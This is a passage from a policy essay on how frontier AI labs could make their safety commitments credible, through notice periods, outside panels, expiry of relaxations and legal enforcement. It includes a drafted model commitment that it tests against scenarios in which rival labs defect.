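A notice period would give critics time to object before a change takes effect. On the figures used earlier, a lab loses 10 by waiting a year while its rivals go ahead, so it would lose about 0.8 by waiting 30 days, far less than the 5 it would lose by breaking its word. A lab could therefore credibly promise 30 days' notice even in a race.

If Anthropic had been required to give 30 days' notice when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the change would have taken effect on 13 June, 22 days after the release of Claude Opus 4. The company would have had to delay the model, protect it against skilled insiders until then, or give notice in April. Giving notice in April would have been easy if the company had already made up its mind.

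A requirement to give advance notice of changes needs an exception for emergencies, since a rule can turn out to be harmful. Suppose a required test gives a model internet access, and the lab discovers that the model can break into other companies' systems. The lab should stop the test that day. Requiring notice only for changes that reduce protection would allow this.

Someone has to decide whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. Anthropic's July revision tightened one rule and loosened others, and a company could always describe such a mix as an overall improvement. It is safer to judge each edit separately and treat it as a weakening if it permits anything the old text forbade.

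### Models already in training

A company has the strongest motive to weaken a rule when it has a model that the rule would hold back. It could remove that motive by promising that each model will meet the rules in force when its training began, and any stricter ones adopted since. Weakening a rule would then help only later models.

If a lab takes six months to train and test a model, a rule relaxed today would not affect any release for six months. Outsiders would have time to examine the change, and the people proposing it would know less about which model it would help. This is close to Kydland and Prescott's idea that a policymaker should choose rules before a particular temptation arises.

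The promise would need a definition of when training begins, because labs build new models from old ones and may train several at once. Otherwise, a lab could start a small run under today's rules and keep adding to it for years, or relabel an old run as a new one. The promise might also bind a lab to a bad test. Nobody could measure Anthropic's six-fold margin, so holding a model to it for six more months would have protected no one. An outside body could grant exceptions for such cases if it published them.

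### Outside approval

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the beginnings of such a role. It can already choose when outsiders review a risk report, but Anthropic can change the policy without the Trust's consent. If the Trust could veto changes that weaken the policy, executives who want to relax a rule would have to persuade people who don't work for them. This veto would matter more now that Anthropic has public shareholders.

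The objection is that trustees may know less about AI than the staff and may be slow or overcautious. They could also end up approving whatever the company proposes, since they depend on it for most of what they know. A deadline of a few weeks would limit the delay, and letting the trustees hear from an embedded evaluator would help with the other problems.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date can work for or against the public, depending on what expires. If a promise lapses after a year unless the company renews it, the company can retreat by doing nothing. It makes more sense to put the expiry date on any relaxation of the promise. A company that lowers a safeguard for 90 days would then have to restore it or announce a new decision and give new reasons. Escape clauses in trade agreements are similar.

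Setting dates for goals is also useful because anyone can see when a deadline is missed. Anthropic, for example, has promised a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December and one on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

### The case for flexibility

Anthropic has always called its policy a living document. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company "has always had the ability to revise the RSP", even if people had the impression that it had bound itself permanently. The company now avoids listing specific controls for future models because it has found such lists "overly rigid". Much of the policy's history supports keeping it open to revision. If Anthropic had been unable to change its 2023 policy, it would still be running rushed evaluations every three months.

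Flexibility weakens a commitment, as Mowshowitz put bluntly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." If a company may change its plan at will, a rival can learn little from it about what the company will do next year. The company can keep the freedom to improve its methods and still accept limits on how it lowers protection. If only weakenings required notice and outside approval, most revisions would be unaffected.

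Critics also affect how openly companies weaken their commitments. Suppose a lab loses 2 points of reputation if it weakens a commitment openly. If it does so silently, it loses 5 points if someone notices and none otherwise. The lab then does better to stay silent if the chance of discovery is below 40%. When watchdogs compare every version, someone is likely to notice a deleted sentence, so the lab does better to announce the deletion. A new reading of an old sentence may have only a 20% chance of discovery, which makes the expected loss from staying silent 1 point, less than the 2 it would lose by announcing the change.

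Better tracking of edits could push companies to reinterpret their promises instead of amending them. The remedy is to make companies log their interpretations too. Whenever the officer in charge decides what an unclear term means for a real model, the company would have to publish the decision and treat any later change to it as an amendment.

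## A model commitment, drafted and tested

A promise that covers floors, rivals, evidence, releases and amendments can fit on one page. The example below, which no company has adopted, is for an imaginary lab with four serious rivals. It is meant to settle in advance what the lab must do if a rival drops its safeguards.

### Published drafting advice

Some of the earliest advice dealt with careless rivals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed letting a developer continue if it thought other developers posed an unacceptably high risk and it had tried all other ways of preventing that risk, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe. That is admirably frank, but METR let the developer decide when the exception applied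 and didn't limit how long it could last.

Later templates focus more on how a framework is amended than on what competitors do. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to describe how they will update a framework, including any events that prompt a revision and any special approvals, but has no component on competitors. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, provides for a changelog with reasons, approval by the people who oversee and check risk management, and publication within 30 days of a material change. METR's *Published company policies* describes this template as an illustration, not a recommendation.

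### The specimen

Three lists would accompany the text. List A contains modest safeguards, such as basic filters that block help with weapons. List B contains costlier ones, such as stricter filters, security against skilled insiders, and monitoring of all internal use. List C names the four rivals.

> **1. Floor.** We will keep the safeguards in list A on every model we release or use, whatever any other developer does.

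The floor stops the least careful company from setting everybody's level of protection. The lab loses some business by keeping to it when rivals are careless, so list A can include only safeguards that the lab would be willing to keep despite that loss. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could also promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would suit a floor because outsiders can check a number.

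> **2. Stronger duty.** We will also keep the safeguards in list B, starting 30 days after all four labs in list C have accepted this same text.

No lab has to be the only one following list B, and none can join with a weaker version. But any of the four can prevent the duty from starting, and a plaintiff could describe the matching texts as an agreement between competitors.

> **3. Defection.** Another developer defects if, for more than 14 days, it offers the public a model that crosses the same danger thresholds as ours without a safeguard that list B requires. A developer that has accepted this text also defects if it drops such a safeguard on models it uses internally.

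This prevents the lab from treating every accident as a betrayal, and the 14 days give a rival time to fix a broken filter. The definition will miss any reckless conduct that its drafters didn't think of.

> **4. Proof.** Only a panel of three people with no financial stake in any AI developer may declare a defection. To do so, the panel must find, based on at least two independent pieces of evidence, that a defection is more than 75% likely to have occurred. It will rule within 30 days of a complaint, and we will keep our safeguards until it does.

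The lab benefits from concluding that its rivals have defected, so an outside panel has to decide whether they have. Using the panel means paying its fees and accepting a delay of up to a month. The 75% threshold is appropriate if wrongly dropping a safeguard would do three times as much harm as wrongly keeping it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, says that under voluntary commitments "no forum exists before which labs must justify safety decisions". The panel would be a small forum of that kind. It could adopt Anthropic's existing strict rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports, which exclude anyone who is related to or lives with someone at the company.

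> **5. Release.** While a declared defection lasts, we may lower the safeguard that the defector lacks, but only on models no more capable than the defector's and never below list A. This permission lasts no more than 90 days without a new ruling. We will restore the safeguard within 14 days of a ruling that the defector complies.

The lab doesn't have to maintain a safeguard that a rival has made useless, and the time limit stops a temporary concession from becoming permanent. The public bears some extra risk while the concession lasts. The comparison of capabilities resembles a rule in METR's example framework, which requires strong security only for models at least as capable as one that anybody can download. Unlike METR's automatic exemption, this one needs a ruling and expires.

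> **6. Notice.** Within five working days of any complaint, ruling, release or restoration, we will publish what happened and which safeguards we are changing. If we use a release, we will also publish how dangerous our models are in absolute terms.

Outsiders can then see a retreat as it happens. The lab has to admit the danger from its own models at an awkward moment. METR recommended in 2023 that labs make this admission to their board and the authorities, and this commitment requires them to make it to the public too.

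> **7. Amendment.** We may weaken this text, including this clause, only if at least 30 days have passed since we published our reasons and a marked-up copy. The weaker text will never apply to a model whose pretraining began before we published those documents.

With a public notice period, the lab can't rewrite a rule to release a nearly finished model, but it may be stuck with a bad rule for months. None of the update clauses that METR quoted from twelve companies' policies in December 2025 sets a minimum notice period. Microsoft, for example, promises to publish updates when it adopts them, "where appropriate".

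The start of pretraining is a usable dividing line. According to European Commission guidelines quoted in METR's example framework, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the developer later builds from that run counts as the same model. A lab therefore couldn't escape an old rule by renaming a retrained model.

### A rival releases a strong model without safeguards

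Suppose all five labs have accepted the text, and one of them launches a model that gives anybody dangerous help with biology. The others can test the model that day. If it still has no filter after 14 days, they complain, and the panel has until day 44 to rule. Each of the other labs keeps its own filter throughout. On the figures used earlier, a lab loses about 1.2 by waiting 44 days, much less than the 5 it would lose by breaking its word, so it can credibly promise to wait.

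If the panel declares a defection, the lab may replace its strict filter with the basic one in list A for 90 days. It must keep its security and internal monitoring, because the rival hasn't dropped those. If the rival adds a proper filter a month later, the panel ends the release and the lab has 14 days to restore its strict filter.

Even if the rival has published its weights, the lab's release from the commitment loses value over time, because it doesn't cover the lab's newer models once they surpass the one the rival published.

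The draft handles one part of this case badly, because the ruling releases all four careful labs at once and their small concessions could add up to a large one. To prevent this, the panel could specify the exact change every lab may make, such as removing the filter for one category of question, and forbid anything further.

### A rumour of defection proves false

A newspaper reports that a rival has quietly switched off its internal monitoring, and two other outlets repeat the story. All three reports come from the same former employee, so they count as one piece of evidence. The lab may complain to the panel but must keep its own safeguards. The rival's embedded evaluator finds that the monitoring is still running, and the panel dismisses the complaint.

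So far the draft gives the right result, except that the notice clause required the lab to publish its complaint within five working days. The accusation may have been public for three weeks before the panel rejected it. A lab could exploit this by filing complaints to embarrass a competitor. Publishing each complaint together with the ruling would be better. The public would learn of true complaints up to a month later, but could still see which labs repeatedly made false ones. Making a lab pay the panel's fees when its complaint fails would also help.

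The panel could also declare a defection that didn't happen. The lab may then lower a safeguard, and the innocent rival could complain that the lab has defected, so one mistake could release everybody in turn. The definition therefore needs another sentence: "A lab that uses a release within its limits does not defect." The innocent rival would have to ask the panel to reopen the case, and would be at a disadvantage until the panel did.

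### One major lab never signs

If one of the four named rivals refuses, the stronger duty never begins. The lab is then bound only by its floor, and so are the three rivals that were willing to do more. This is a bad result because the lab most opposed to safeguards decides for all five.

The lab could start once three of the four rivals have accepted. In the earlier example with five labs, four adopters would each receive 4 and pay 3. If the holdout's unprotected model destroys a share d of that benefit, adopting is still worthwhile when

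4(1 − d) > 3,

so d has to be below 25%. A holdout probably does less damage than that to the value of security and internal monitoring, but more to the value of filters.

The repaired clause would therefore split list B. Security and internal monitoring would become binding once three rivals sign, and the stricter filters only once all four do. A lone holdout would still free-ride, though the signers could threaten to raise the threshold at a yearly review.

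A list of names also goes out of date. If the lab updates the list itself, it can add a company that will never agree and so postpone the stricter filters indefinitely. The panel should update the list once a year, using a published test of how capable each developer's best model is.

### A rival defects in secret

Suppose a rival accepts the text, then stops monitoring its internal models for six months before an insider reveals it. The lab, unaware of this, has kept up its own monitoring. The rival restores the safeguard as soon as the story comes out. Because the defection has ended, the lab cannot invoke the release clause, and the rival keeps whatever lead it gained.

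Letting the lab drop its own monitoring for six months in return would only add a second danger. The case exposes a mistake in the release clause. If the rival had refused to restore its monitoring, the lab could have reduced its own, even though the lab's monitoring protects people from the lab's models just as well as before. The clause should cover only filters and other safeguards against misuse by the public.

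But the rival then faces no penalty under the commitment's text. On the earlier payoffs, going ahead undetected gains it 2 a year, so six months of cheating gained it 1. If exposure would lower its payoff by 5 through damage to its reputation, it expects to gain from cheating whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below 20%.

Each lab could put a large sum into a trust when it signs, and lose it if the panel finds that it defected, even if it has since stopped. A deposit worth another 5 would lower the break-even chance to 10%. But for a leading lab, 5 is half of what it would gain in a year of racing, which might be billions of dollars. Raising the chance of exposure above 20% is probably cheaper, so it would be better to require every signer to have an embedded evaluator confirm each month that the list B safeguards are still in place. The rival would still keep any lead it had gained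 before the evaluator noticed.

### The lab wants to relax a duty for commercial reasons

Suppose the lab's customers complain that the strict biology filter blocks legitimate work, and a rival with the same filter is winning contracts on price. No one has defected, so the lab is still bound by its commitment. To weaken the filter rule, it has to amend the text with 30 days' notice and state its reasons, though the draft doesn't forbid commercial ones. The weaker rule applies only to models whose pretraining starts after the notice, so if training and testing take six months, the lab gets no commercial benefit for at least that long.

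The clause is meant to cause that delay, but the delay is harmful if the customers are right. If the filter is blocking vaccine researchers and stopping hardly anyone dangerous, the lab would still have to keep it on its present models for as long as it sells them. The panel should be able to approve a replacement that protects the public equally well, and should publish its decision. The lab could try to pass off a weaker filter as a better one, so the panel would need the power to order tests of both filters.

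The lab might also keep the text and claim that a looser filter still satisfies it. The draft can't guard against this unless it requires the lab to publish its interpretations as well as its amendments. The lab could also abandon the commitment without following the amendment clause. No wording can prevent that, so the commitment needs somebody outside the lab's management who can penalise the lab for breaking it.

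### Contracts

The lab could sign a contract with someone who would want to enforce it. A contract with the other four labs would give each of them the right to sue, but it would also strengthen any antitrust case against the labs. Large customers are safer partners. The contract could let a hospital group or a bank cancel and recover its money if the panel finds a breach. But some customers may prefer the less restricted model and choose not to cancel.

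A trust holding the lab's deposit would have no commercial interest in the lab's next model. The trust's terms should forbid returning the money early, to avoid the flaw Schelling noticed in the house buyer's bet. Lawyers would need to draft the terms carefully, since American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the likely loss.

### Boards and trustees

Williams and Freund also proposed requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability. The specimen could require a board or group of trustees to approve any weakening of the text and any use of a release.

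Their power depends on who can overrule them. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A veto written only into a safety policy would be weak against people with that much control. The lab could strengthen it by putting it in the company's charter, which shareholders must vote to change, though this would help little if the founders controlled the vote.

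Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. If such a company is listed, shareholders who together own $2 million of its stock can sue directors who fail to do this. An investor who cared about safety could easily buy that much. But Delaware law gives directors wide protection if their decision was informed and they had no personal interest in it, so a board that carefully considered breaking the promise would probably win.

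### Securities disclosure

A publicly traded lab could repeat the seven clauses in its annual report and confirm each year that it had kept them. It would then risk a lawsuit from investors if it secretly stopped keeping them.

Liability to investors works better against concealment than against a broken promise. Investors normally need to show that they lost money because of a false statement. If the lab drops an expensive filter and its sales rise, its shareholders may have no loss to claim. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company had warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning helps protect a company from claims by its investors without obliging it to reduce the risk.

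Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing offered little to anyone but investors and called for a second prospectus about the risks to the public. The notices in the specimen would supply part of that second prospectus, but securities law alone wouldn't give an injured member of the public a claim.

### Consumer protection and state law

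Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. After seven companies made AI safety pledges to the White House in 2023, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the Commission could act against them for breaking a public promise. Kelley Drye agreed in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, but noted that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway. The model commitment gives less leeway because anyone can check whether its 30-day period has passed.

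The Commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes a July 2026 draft policy that confirms AI products are not exempt from Section 5. Under the usual test, a statement or omission is deceptive only if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A subscriber might choose a chatbot because of its filters, but few would choose one because of how its developer monitors internal models, which may pose the worst dangers.

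States can bring similar cases. On 15 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A lab can reduce its exposure to a deception claim by promising less, but making no promises at all is no defence to a claim that its conduct endangered people.

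A more direct method is to put all seven clauses into the framework that California law requires a lab to publish and follow. Breaking them would then violate the law, as would deleting them without the promised notice. METR's example framework points out that the law's ban on false statements also covers a developer's statements about its own compliance.

Watchdogs are already using the law in this way. In September the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Illinois, like California and New York, has enacted such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

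California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small to change a leading lab's decision by itself. The state's power to investigate may matter more. In late September, Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating incidents involving its models (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). An official who can demand a company's records is more likely than a rival or customer to discover that a safeguard disappeared months ago. A lab that wanted people to believe the specimen commitment could therefore adopt it under the California law and place its deposit with a trust, so that the state could help establish a breach and the trust could make it expensive.
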